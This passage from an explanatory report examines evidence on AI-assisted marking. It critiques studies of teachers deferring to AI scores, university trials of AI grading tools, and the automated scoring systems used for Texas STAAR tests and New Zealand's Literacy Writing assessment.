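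For each rating, the analysis multiplies how much the AI label changes the rating by how strongly the rating is associated with the fairness gap. The product is the indirect effect. In the harsh case, the indirect effect was 0.218 through ability, which the paper describes as 73% of the total effect, and 0.143 through responsibility, or 47%.

From this, Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers saw the harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague and therefore corrected its score less. They suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. However, they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both cases, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. Megalokonomou also told Dolan that the teachers had rated the AI as less competent than a colleague.

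Both statements can't be true of the harsh case. A smaller disadvantage is still a disadvantage, so it can't be the reason that teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague. The positive indirect effect doesn't settle the matter either, because two negative numbers also have a positive product:

| Case | Effect of the AI label on rated ability | Teachers who rated the grader as more able had | Indirect effect |
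|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, as the paper explains it | Raises it | A wider gap | Positive |
| Harsh, if teachers rated the AI lower | Lowers it | A narrower gap | Positive |
| Lenient | Lowers it | A wider gap | Negative |

The middle row agrees with what the paper reports about the ratings themselves. It could also arise simply because some people are generous with every kind of rating. In the harsh case, a generous teacher gives the student more than 5, which narrows the gap, and also rates the first grader well. In the lenient case, a generous teacher leaves the student's score too high, which widens the gap. This would produce the signs in the last two rows even if no teacher took strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

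The researchers adjusted for how generously each teacher had marked a sample exercise earlier in the survey, but one exercise can't fully measure a teacher's generosity. The public data would show which of the two harsh rows is right.

The percentages are also based on a total that doesn't match the mediation analysis. In such an analysis, the indirect effect and the remaining direct effect should add up to the total effect. They add up to 0.342 for ability and to nearly the same for the other four ratings, but the paper divides by the 0.300 from its main analysis. Dividing by 0.342 gives 64% for ability and about 42% for responsibility. These shares still add up to more than 100% because teachers who rated a grader well on one of the five qualities usually rated it well on the others, which makes it hard to say which opinion mattered.

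Another difficulty is that the teachers rated the grader after choosing a score, so a teacher who had left the 5 in place might have called the grader competent to justify that choice. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive. The explanation that strictness looks like competence depends on this analysis, but the finding about the label doesn't, because the label was assigned at random.

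### How the task differs from real marking

Each teacher in the experiment reviewed one answer, in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes. The only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no student received the score. With so little at stake, teachers may have skimmed the page and left the score roughly unchanged, so they might correct more errors in a real class.

However, the task was much easier than real marking. The checklist already showed which parts of the answer were correct, so teachers only had to notice that four correct parts out of five don't add up to 5 out of 10. In a real tool, the AI would also produce the checklist, and teachers would have to read the answer to find out whether the checklist was right. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely either more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

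The AI in the experiment was only a label, with no explanation for its score and no track record. Every score was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often teachers change correct scores to wrong ones, which is the other half of the review formula.

The teachers were older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average, compared with 40), and more of them had doctorates (8%, compared with about 2%). Older teachers deferred less and more highly educated ones deferred more, so if these subgroup results are real, the two differences would at least partly offset each other.

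The study by Goulas and colleagues may well be the first to test teachers on wrong scores with randomly assigned labels. They call it the first experimental evidence on whether experts can oversee and correct algorithmic input, but that claim is too broad, since Agarwal and colleagues released their experiment with radiologists as a working paper in 2023.

### Other numbers that pull a marker

A score is not the only number from an AI that can affect a grade. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers mark the same Chinese-language paper about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from a fictitious program that estimated how much of the paper an AI had written, either 7% or 87%. For half the teachers, four rather formulaic sentences also appeared in red, with a note about checking them. The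 average marks out of 100 were:

| Reported AI content | No highlighting | Four sentences in red |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Without highlighting, the paper's mark was almost 13 points lower when the report showed 87% than when it showed 7%. Highlighting lowered the mark by another 9 points at 87%, but made no significant difference at 7%.

The teachers seem to have believed the report and marked the paper down for it. Du and colleagues describe the percentage as an anchor, but this can't be anchoring in the simplest sense, because a teacher drawn towards the number 87 would have given a higher mark. The lower mark may be a reasonable penalty if the teachers thought the student hadn't written the work. Their ratings for logical structure are harder to justify, because whether a machine wrote an argument doesn't affect how logical it is. Those ratings fell from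 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7 without highlighting and to 2.9 with it, apparently because suspicion about authorship affected how the teachers judged unrelated qualities.

The differences in marks are so large, about two and a half standard deviations between the 7% and 87% reports, that they may not carry over to ordinary marking. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used a detection tool, and real reports often give less extreme numbers. No group marked the paper without a report, so the 7% report may also have raised marks by reassuring teachers. Still, the experiment suggests that an exam board that hides AI scores from its markers should consider what else they see on screen.

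The best direct measurement of anchoring comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's estimate in view. Researchers in this field usually express the pull of a suggestion as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

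A teacher who would have given an essay a 4, but settles on 5 after seeing the AI's 6, gives the AI's score a weight of 0.5. The experts' average weight was 0.51, so they moved about halfway to the AI's score. They did so whether it made their estimates better or worse, and moved further under time pressure. The Greek teachers' gaps would correspond to similar weights, 0.46 to 0.64, if they would all have given the fair score without a suggestion and none of them had overshot.

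Moving halfway to the AI's suggestion is the best policy when the AI and the expert are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, as the averaging formula shows. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight. In the Greek experiment, the checklist showed that the suggestion was wrong, so the right weight was zero. Reviewers therefore need to know when to move, and an average weight can't show whether they do or go halfway every time.

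If time pressure makes anchoring worse, that is a problem for schools that adopt AI drafts to save time. A teacher with 120 essays to return by Monday is more likely to rely on the suggested scores than a volunteer checking one answer. Some university courses avoid the problem with an interface that leaves the score blank.

### Trials that could fill the gaps

The Greek team has registered three further experiments that address several of these weaknesses, but none appears to have published results yet. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers to grade several short pieces of work each. For each piece, the teacher gets no suggestion, an AI's suggested score, or the same score with a sentence explaining it and some context about the task. Some of the suggested scores are wrong.

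This design includes teachers who mark without a suggestion, a group the first experiment lacked. It could also help estimate how many wrong scores teachers catch and how many right ones they wrongly change, the two unknowns in the review formula. And it would show whether an explanation helps teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones or just makes them accept more of both.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers to mark the same real handwritten script under different student names, to see whether the name changes the score. A third of the teachers work without AI, a third can consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third get an assistant trained to be either fair or harsh. If teachers favour certain names, the experiment will show whether AI reduces this bias or adds to it. It could also show whether a harsh assistant lowers every student's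 score equally or whether teachers follow it mainly for some students.

The third experiment tests the remedy that Goulas and colleagues recommend. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a plan to enrol 1,200 teachers in an eight-week course on AI, half of them straight away and half later. After five weeks, a random half of the first group learns how to check AI output for errors and bias, while the other half learns about digital tools without AI, such as online quizzes. At several points, all the teachers grade work with AI suggestions of varying strictness, so the researchers can see whether those who learned to check AI become more willing to raise a score that is too low.

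## Trials of AI-assisted marking in university courses

The Greek teachers each reviewed one answer, and no student was waiting for the score. Several universities have tested AI-assisted marking on real coursework, where the same people mark for weeks, students act on the comments, and researchers can time the work. But these trials usually don't include AI scores known to be wrong, so it is hard to tell how many of the AI's mistakes the markers caught.

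### Essay comments in a Michigan economics course

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested a tool called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The course had 354 students, and its 11 TAs marked 1,366 essays between January and April 2025. Students wrote two essays, one about government policy in the market for almond milk and one about a market failure in the news. For each essay, they submitted a first draft, received comments from a TA, and handed in a revised draft for a grade.

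FeedbackWriter, which runs on GPT-4o, checks each essay against a rubric of about 35 items. For each item, such as that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption, it finds the sentences in which the student tries to address the item, assesses whether the essay meets it, and drafts a comment. The comment is praise if the essay meets the item. Otherwise it is a question that hints at the gap without giving the answer away, such as how consumers choose between the two milks.

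The TA sees the essay with the relevant sentences highlighted, a coloured checkbox showing the AI's judgement, and two suggested comments, one from the AI and one that instructors had written for earlier classes. The boxes for the final comment and the score start empty. The TA has to insert a suggestion or write a new comment, so a person chooses every comment that students receive.

This protects comments better than it protects scores. The TA types in the score, but the checkboxes already show the AI's judgement on every item, and each judgement stands unless the TA changes it. All the interviewed TAs said they used these judgements to work out the scores, so leaving the score box empty doesn't remove the risk of anchoring.

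For the first essay, Lu and colleagues randomly assigned some TAs, along with their class sections, to FeedbackWriter and the others to a version that looked the same but had no AI suggestions. TAs without the AI could still consult the rubric and the old comments in a spreadsheet. The two groups swapped versions for the second essay, so nearly every student and TA experienced both, which matters in a trial with only 11 TAs.

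With FeedbackWriter, the average score rose from 47 to 69 out of 100 between drafts, and from 50 to 67 without it. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and for differences between students and TAs, the researchers estimated that the AI raised scores by 5 points, or about two rubric items. They report an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations, equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

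That comparison is too generous. Final draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. An effect size of 0.50 implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is presumably the variation left after the adjustments.

A bigger worry is that GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same judging step that had produced the TAs' suggestions. Students with AI-assisted comments were therefore getting advice on how to score well with the system that would grade them. The researchers didn't use the TAs' grades because these varied too much between TAs.

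To check the AI scorer, a human expert made 2,100 rubric judgements on 60 essays, and GPT-4o matched 84.6% of them. This is reassuring overall, but it doesn't show that the scorer was equally accurate for both groups. The check would have been more convincing if people had scored a sample of final drafts without knowing which had received AI-assisted comments.

Students improved more when their TA adopted more of the AI's critical comments. Each additional comment adopted was associated with a final score about half a point higher. But the TAs chose how many comments to use, so this could partly reflect more conscientious TAs or students whose mistakes were easier to fix.

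The day after the final draft was due, students could take an optional quiz on the same economics. The two groups did about equally well. The group without AI scored 0.7 points higher after adjustment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis held the quality of the final draft constant, which could hide any learning that came from writing a better revision, but the researchers estimated that such learning would add only about half a point. They suggest that a single revision gives too little practice to affect a quiz.

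In Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, one of the researchers says that AI designed this way "can help students learn more effectively". The trial found that students wrote better essays, but not that they learned more.

### Why 88.7% agreement does not show accuracy

The TAs kept 88.7% of FeedbackWriter's rubric judgements and flipped the other 11.3%. This flip rate doesn't show how accurate the final judgements were. The TAs would have flipped 11.3% if the AI was wrong on 11.3% of the items and they caught every error. They would also have flipped 11.3% if it was wrong on 25% and they caught 45% of the errors, but then about 14% of the final judgements would be wrong.

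The expert's 2,100 judgements give a rough idea of which case is closer to the truth. The AI disagreed with the expert on 15.4% of items. If it was wrong that often on the essays the TAs marked, they left more than a quarter of its errors uncorrected, even if every flip was a correction. The share may be nearly half, because the paper also reports an average of 2.83 flips per essay, which is only 8% of the items. These estimates depend on one expert, though, and the TAs may have been right in some cases where the expert disagreed with the AI.

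Flips also reveal wrongly withheld credit better than wrongly given credit. TAs said the AI was usually too strict, and they found it easy to spot where it had withheld credit by mistake. They had more trouble noticing when it had given too much, and one TA admitted that in such cases "I might skip over something." The errors they missed were therefore probably mostly cases of too much credit.

TAs reversed about 4.5 of the AI's judgements per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a clearer rubric. Different TAs used the AI for each assignment, so the drop can't be due to the same people becoming complacent, but the second group may have been more willing to accept the AI's judgements. The TAs said they formed their own opinions before consulting the AI, but the logs can't confirm this because the AI's judgements were on the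 screen throughout.

The TAs' scores also varied less between TAs when they used FeedbackWriter. The researchers interpret this as better consistency, and it may be, but markers who all rely on the same AI would also give similar scores.

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) describes an AI marking tool on a study platform called Studitory. Users overrode the AI's mark on 92 of 3,166 answers (2.9%). The researchers acknowledge that override logs can't show whether users agreed with the other marks, and no user recorded a reason for an override.

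### Grading first and seeing the AI afterwards

Mahinpei and colleagues studied a machine learning course in which 11 teaching assistants marked the homework of 88 students over a semester. The assistants received AI-drafted comments for a random half of the answers, and saw them only after grading.

After reading the drafts, the TAs said they would have given a lower grade to 3.9% of those answers, or about 55 out of 1,410. Several said the drafts had caught mistakes they had missed in long solutions. This gives a rough idea of what careful people overlook when they work alone. But nobody checked whether the AI was right in these cases, and a TA who has just read a confident criticism may agree with it too easily.

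Comments were optional in this course, and the drafts made TAs 10.8 percentage points more likely to write one. Among the answers for which the software recorded the TAs' time, 32% of those with a draft received a comment, compared with 22% of those without. Students rated comments written with and without a draft equally useful.

The TAs used the drafts less as the semester went on, a decline that a two-week trial would have missed. When a draft was available, they used it in 60% of their comments on the first homework but in only 34% on the fourth. One TA stopped reading the drafts near the end of the semester because the grading had to get done.

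### Handwritten mathematics in Brussels

In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had an AI propose test scores. Students in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel took six ten-minute tests on paper, each with two exercises. Together, the tests could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

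The researchers scanned the tests and cropped the images to just the answers, so that nothing sent to the AI identified the student. GPT-5.1 then marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a grading key that gave points for each step. The highest of the five scores became the provisional score. An instructor or TA saw the student's answer, all five scores and the AI's reasoning, and either accepted the provisional score or overruled it.

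The researchers chose the highest of the five scores because they considered marking a student too low worse than marking too high. This makes the AI more lenient. If the scores vary at random along a bell curve, the highest will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the curve's average. With a standard deviation of half a point, the provisional score would be about 0.6 points too high. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that using the highest score made the AI exceed both human graders more often, and by more. The reviewer therefore starts from a generous score, which students are unlikely to complain about.

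The system also flagged answers whose five scores differed a lot. This didn't work well, because no cut-off separated harmless variation from real errors. One likely reason is that repeated marking exposes random errors, but not a misreading of the key that the model repeats each time. GPT-5.1 misread an early key that gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and gave those points for any factorisation, even one irrelevant to the problem.

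GPT-5.1 also tended to give full marks when it found something that looked like the right final answer, even if the solution was incomplete. The researchers improved the keys by splitting each solution into steps worth two or three points and listing the acceptable alternatives. They found that the key affected the results more than any other part of the system.

The study tested whether the AI agreed with people as well as people agree with each other. Six experienced graders marked answers by hand and with the AI's provisional score and reasoning in view. For each of six questions, two graders marked the same 30 answers. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between each pair of markers, using the median of GPT-5.1's five scores.

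| Question | Two graders, by hand | First grader and GPT-5.1 | Second grader and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, question 2A | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Test 3, question 2B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test 4, question 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Test 4, question 2A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Test 5, question 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Test 5, question 2A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Agreement between people and agreement with the AI cannot be compared in this table, because the graders in the first column worked independently, while those in the other two could see the AI's score. A grader who accepted every score without reading the answer would agree with GPT-5.1 almost perfectly. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agreement with the AI was similar to agreement between people, and sometimes better.

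The paper makes a fairer comparison using scores from graders who marked by hand. These scores typically differed from GPT-5.1's by one point out of 10, which was also the typical difference between two graders.

GPT-5.1 did worse on unusual answers. When graders worked with the AI, about 3% of the comparisons between a grader and GPT-5.1 showed a larger gap than any between two people. In at least some of these cases, the AI had misread the answer or the answer key, and the graders had noticed. The typical gap between graders and the AI shrank when they could see its score, but the average gap barely changed because these few large disagreements remained. The researchers see this pattern as a sign of anchoring.

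The 3% leaves out any wrong scores that the graders accepted, because those produced no disagreement, and the published analysis doesn't count them.

### How much time the AI saved

The Brussels graders marked about 23% faster with the AI. This is the best measurement of time saved on scoring in a course, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%, and the figure in the paper's introduction is 16%. After everyone had warmed up on 15 practice answers, half the graders marked by hand first and half started with the AI.

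In the raw timings, graders averaged about 32 seconds per answer by hand and 26 with the AI. They seem to have needed practice, since the AI saved about 6% of their time in the first of two rounds and 37% in the second, although the two rounds used different questions.

These timings leave out writing detailed keys, scanning the tests and checking that the software had read each student's number correctly. At about 6.5 seconds saved per answer, it takes about 560 answers to make up for an extra hour spent on a grading key, so a course with 100 students would have to reuse the question for several years. However, the comparison put the AI at a disadvantage, because the graders who marked by hand worked on scans and had a spreadsheet already set up, which is quicker than marking on paper.

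AI did not save TAs time in the two courses where they wrote comments. Michigan's TAs took about as long with FeedbackWriter as without it, but their comments averaged 286 words per essay, compared with 157 without it. In the machine learning course, TAs spent about 11 seconds longer per answer when an AI draft was available, partly because they had to check and edit it.

Other evidence that AI saves marking time is weaker. In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) had six assessors in Australia mark trainee teachers' portfolios in a workshop. The average time fell from 79 minutes without the AI to about 13 with it. But the assessors marked a different portfolio each time and always used the AI second, and the times with the AI were approximate.

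The portfolios usually take three to four hours to assess. The researchers had asked the assessors to form their own judgement before looking at the AI's, which would be hard to do properly in 13 minutes. The assessors attributed the saving to having less to write, but they may also have read less. The AI's feedback and the assessors' reached different conclusions on 15% of the judgements, usually where the evidence was implicit or depended on context. That is a lot of disagreement to resolve in an assessment that decides whether someone can become a teacher.

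Some reported time savings are calculated from assumptions rather than measured. *Edhivo* (2026) reports that its grading platform for universities saves more than eight hours on a class of 200. This figure is based on assumed times of five minutes per student for marking by hand and two and a half minutes for checking the AI's marks.

According to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), initial results from a trial in UK universities and colleges, supported by the sector body Jisc, suggest that AI marking with proper human oversight may save academics no time in the long run.

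### Letting students catch the errors

Reviewing AI marks before release takes time, and an earlier trial mostly skipped this step. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, studied short-answer questions in four undergraduate courses in 2023–24. The instructor marked and commented on about ten randomly chosen answers to each question. GPT-4 then marked the rest, using the instructor's marked answers as examples. It marked 88% of the 3,080 answers from 271 students, and any student could ask for a person to mark an answer again.

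No answer had both a human and an AI mark, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement directly. Instead, they checked how well a student's performance on the rest of the test predicted the mark for each answer. If GPT-4 had marked almost at random, this link would have been much weaker for its marks than for the instructors'. Overall, the link was about equally strong for both, but it was significantly weaker for GPT-4 in two of the courses and significantly stronger in another.

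Students asked for a new mark on 1.4% of answers, and the rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher for answers marked by a person than for those marked by AI. Heinrich and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but it is based on roughly eight requests about human-marked answers, too few to show that the AI made fewer serious errors. The only request that had much effect resulted from a person's mistake in copying the AI's output into the grading system.

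Appeals could also catch harsh errors but not lenient ones, because no student appealed a mark for being too high. Students who rarely challenge a teacher would gain less from appeals than confident students. Heinrich and colleagues say that students at their university seldom contest grades.

Students were about 2 percentage points more likely to call the feedback on a test helpful if a person had marked at least one of the answers. Among students with lower admission test scores, the difference was about 6 points. The researchers conclude that AI makes instructors much more productive, since the instructors gave detailed comments to classes averaging almost 70 students. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't time the instructors or test whether students learned more.

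### Using the AI as a second marker

Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, propose a more targeted use of staff time. Staff would mark every exam, then recheck those where the AI's score is far from theirs, which is close to the checking design that the GRE used. They tried this on 70 handwritten exams from a Hong Kong sociology course, which an instructor and two TAs had already marked, so it was not a live trial.

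Given model answers, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini produced exam totals that correlated with the human totals at 0.80 or more. The correlation was much less stable on single questions, where GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. Both models were also more generous than the human markers on every question. A teacher using this method should therefore compare each exam's gap between AI and human marks with the average gap, because comparing it with zero would flag many ordinary exams.

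Olivos and colleagues flag exams whose score gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, this always picks out about 5% of exams, or three or four out of 70, however many marking errors there are. The number of flagged exams therefore doesn't measure how good the marking was. Testing whether the flags are useful would require re-marking the flagged exams and a random sample of the others without seeing the earlier scores, which the researchers didn't do.

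### How a course could count the errors it misses

Course trials have measured things that a survey experiment can't, such as whether students write better revisions and whether TAs keep using a tool until the end of the semester. They don't yet show how many wrong scores a university's markers would let through. The stakes were also low, since the Brussels tests were worth little and Michigan's first-draft grades didn't count. Most of these trials had between six and eleven markers, so a few unusually careful or careless people could change the results.

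A course could directly measure how often markers miss AI scoring errors by planting some. Instructors could take answers from a previous year that several people had marked independently, attach a wrong AI score to each, and mix them in with current students' work. If markers catch about 60% of the planted errors, it would take about 92 of them to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, or eight or nine for each of 11 TAs. More would be better, because some TAs are more careful than others. The course would also need to include some old answers with correct AI scores, to see how often markers change them. No current student's grade would be at risk, and the TAs could agree to the test in advance without knowing which answers were planted.

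## Public examinations that split marking between machines and people

Course trials involve a handful of markers and a few hundred students, but education authorities in Texas and New Zealand combine machine and human marking for whole year groups. Both have published detailed figures on how often machine and human marks agree. Texas sends human markers the answers its software scores with the least confidence. New Zealand does the same and also sends them the scripts closest to the pass mark.

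### How Texas divides the marking

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every spring from third grade, at about age eight, into high school. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers. Each reading and language arts test now has two short answers, worth one or two points, and an essay. Readers score the essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for language conventions.

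In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began scoring most of these answers with software it calls an automated scoring engine. Cambium Assessment, a testing company, trains the engine on answers that people have already scored. It measures features such as spelling, syntax and paragraphing, along with some features of meaning. In spring 2024 the process worked like this:

1. The engine scored every answer on the English-language tests. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).
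2. Fixed rules gave a zero to answers that were blank, refused the question, were mostly in Spanish or repeated the same text over and over. An essay also got a zero if it had eight words or fewer, or if at least 80% of it was copied from the test. Nobody read these answers.
3. About 10% of the remaining answers, chosen at random, went to people as a check on the engine.
4. Expert markers read the answers that the engine flagged as unusual. It might have met few of the words in training, for example, or its two internal models might have scored an essay more than a point apart.
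5. People also scored the answers on which the engine's confidence was below the 10th percentile.
6. Markers did not see the engine's score, and their own score was final. A second person read every routed essay and a quarter of the routed short answers. An expert settled any disagreement on a short answer and any gap of more than a point on an essay.
7. Cambium retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample, rescored everything and routed any answers that the new version flagged.

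The agency calls the last step "in-window" reprogramming, but in spring 2024 it happened a few days after testing closed. The agency wants human scores back sooner so that it can retrain earlier. The delay also affected quality, because Cambium could use only the human scores that had arrived. It trained and tested the new models on 29% of the random sample for short answers and 17% for essays. Two readers had agreed on the scores for most of these answers, so the engine learned mainly from the easier cases.

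| Spring 2024 | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 6,467,813 | 3,222,575 |
| Zero by fixed rule, nobody reads | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| People score: random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| People score: unusual answer | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| People score: low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Engine's score stands | 70.4% | 60.8% |

Low-confidence answers make up more than 10% of the total because the original engine and the retrained one each flagged the tenth of its scores with the lowest confidence. According to the agency's tables, people scored 2,737,524 of the 9,690,388 answers, or 28.2%, and the engine alone scored the other 71.8%. The agency's introduction gives the engine's share as 72.2%, which would bring the total above 100%, but the same document later gives 71.8%. The engine's share includes roughly 440,000 automatic zeros. These zeros were not in the random sample, so the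 agreement figures don't show whether the fixed rules ever gave a zero to an answer that deserved a mark.

A percentile cut-off also sends about the same share of answers to people however well the engine marks a question. CHiL(L)Grader used a fixed confidence level, so if the model had low confidence in every mark, every answer would have gone to the teacher. In Texas, a weak engine would still mark most of the answers, and the agency relies on the random sample to reveal the problem.

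### How often the engine and people agreed

The agency tests the engine against the testing industry's usual limits for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and average scores. On short answers, the engine's exact agreement with people must also be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people. The engine met these limits on all 24 questions when tested on the random sample. The table shows exact agreement, which for essays is averaged over eight essays and two criteria. It gives two essay figures for the engine because the engine contains two essay models, each trained to imitate one of the two readers.

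| | Two people | Engine and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Short answers, low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Essays, random sample | 66.5% | 66.5% and 70.6% |
| Essays, low confidence | 54.9% | 52.3% and 55.2% |

On the random sample, the engine agreed with human readers slightly more often than the readers agreed with each other, as we would expect from software that has learned the readers' average opinion. The exception was a tenth-grade reading question, where two readers agreed on 84.1% of answers and the engine agreed with readers on 79.5%, only just inside the limit.

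A relative standard is easier to meet on questions where human readers often disagree. On one fourth-grade question, two readers gave the same score to only 67.9% of answers, so the engine passed comfortably with 72.4% agreement. An answer to that question had more than a one in four chance of getting a different score from a second marker, human or machine.

The low-confidence rows show that, for short answers, routing picked out the right ones to send to people. The engine's agreement with people was about 15 points lower on the answers it was unsure of, and people agreed with each other on those answers more often than the engine agreed with them. The random sample contains both kinds of answer, so we can also work out the agreement on the short answers the engine kept. The engine must have matched people on roughly 90% of them, and two people would have matched on about 86%.

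The case for routing essays is weaker. On essays the engine scored with low confidence, two readers agreed on 55% of scores, while one of the engine's two models agreed with a reader on 52% and the other on 55%. These essays were about as hard for people to score as for the engine, and in such cases routing saves labour without improving accuracy. Students whose essays went to people may still have got a more reliable score, because it was the sum of two readers' scores and an expert stepped in when the two were far apart.

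A student's reported essay score is either the sum of two human readers' scores or the engine's prediction of that sum, so it ranges from 0 to 6 for ideas and from 0 to 4 for conventions. On these scales, the engine's score differed from the human total by at least two points on about one essay in ten. The agency has no comparable figure for human readers, because that would require two separate pairs of readers to score the same essay.

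The agency also checked seven groups of students: girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Averaged over each type of question, the engine's scores were within 0.05 standard deviations of the human scores for every group. The tenth-grade reading question failed the agreement rule for boys and for emergent bilingual students, both by a fraction of a point. Gaps between groups were larger on some individual questions but did not consistently favour one group. On the third-grade essay, the engine scored conventions lower than people did, by 0.15 standard deviations for White students and 0.08 for Latino students.

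This is much better evidence than most users of AI marking have, because the random sample is large and the human markers didn't see the engine's scores. But the test compares the engine only with the readers who trained it, so it can't detect a bias they share. The published analysis also isn't an independent evaluation, because it describes Cambium's own procedures and engine.

### What Texas saved and who objected

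When the system started, the agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, according to The Texas Tribune. Two years later, the agency told The Austin Chronicle that it had hired almost 10,000 fewer people in 2024 than in 2023, when it hired about 15,000. It put the net saving at about $9.8 million, much less than the forecast. The starting figures of 6,000 and 15,000 can't both be right unless they count different things, but both sets of numbers imply a cut of about two thirds.

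Some educators told the Tribune that the decision to use the engine caught them by surprise, although the agency had mentioned its interest in automated scoring to legislators in August 2022. Superintendents complained that they couldn't see enough detail about how the engine worked, and several people worried that it would undervalue original writing. The agency replied that the engine doesn't penalise students for writing differently, because it sends unusual answers to people. The agency also objects to the term AI, because the engine doesn't generate text or learn from one answer to the next.

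The most specific complaint was about the number of zeros. The teachers' union Texas AFT pointed out that about eight in ten written answers on the English II test in autumn 2023 got no points, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people had done all the scoring. The agency replied that most students who test in December are retaking a test after a low score. But in the Lewisville district, where some high school students take the test for the first time in December, the superintendent also reported a "drastic increase" in zeros, though she didn't know whether the engine or the question had caused it.

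In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on all eight essays. On the English II essay, it gave a zero to 21% of responses and people gave a zero to 23%. This is some evidence against the theory that the engine gives too many zeros, although the December test used different questions.

Rescoring has become the main point of dispute because the scores affect whole schools. Texas grades schools and districts from A to F largely on STAAR results, and five failing years in a row at one school can lead to a state takeover of its district. Anyone who doubts a student's score on a written answer can pay $50 to have a person score it again, and the agency waives the fee if the score goes up. The Austin Chronicle reports that Dallas submitted more than 5,000 tests and that human scorers raised the scores on about a third of them. In Arlington, rescoring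 raised the results of 38 schools in December 2025, moving at least one from an F to a D.

These results would look similar even if the engine scored as well as a person. Two people give different scores to about 24% of two-point answers, and each test has three written answers. Districts also have good reason to submit the tests whose scores look too low, and many of those scores will rise when anyone marks them again. The agency could check whether the engine is the cause by rescoring answers that people had scored the first time, chosen in the same way, and comparing how many scores rise. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told the Chronicle that the results were a concern but not decisive evidence. He was more worried about monitoring over the years, because "people stop checking".

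In its latest correction, in August 2026, the agency gave extra credit to about 27,200 students after content experts reviewed typed answers of only a word, a number or a phrase. The Texas Tribune reports that simple rules score these answers, and that the experts might, for example, accept "ferst" where the rules had accepted only "first". The correction raised the grades of five districts and nine schools. The agency said that it would not lower anyone's score, and that the engine had scored none of the corrected answers.

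### How New Zealand checks marks near the pass line

In Texas, every point counts towards a student's score and a school's rating. New Zealand's Literacy Writing assessment has only two outcomes that matter, Achieved and Not Achieved, and the country's qualifications authority, NZQA, concentrates human marking on scripts where a small marking error could change the outcome.

Students write one piece of about 150 words and another of 250 to 300. Each piece gets a score from 0 to 4 for each of accuracy, content, language and structure, for a maximum of 32 overall. NZQA built its own marking model in 2024, tested it on scripts from September 2025 and first used it for live marking in May 2026. A commercial product did the live marking in 2025, when automated marking and other changes brought results back 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing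 assessments*. Schools had asked for faster results so that they could help students before the next attempt.

The model is a version of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a language model that NZQA trained further on human-marked scripts and retrains after each round of assessments. NZQA uses separate versions for the short piece and the long one. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, describe how it chose about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total, for human marking in May 2026:

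| Scripts that people mark | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the software as low-confidence or as raising a safety concern | 5,500 |
| Given very low or very high scores by the model | up to 1,000 |
| Close to the pass mark | 10,000 |

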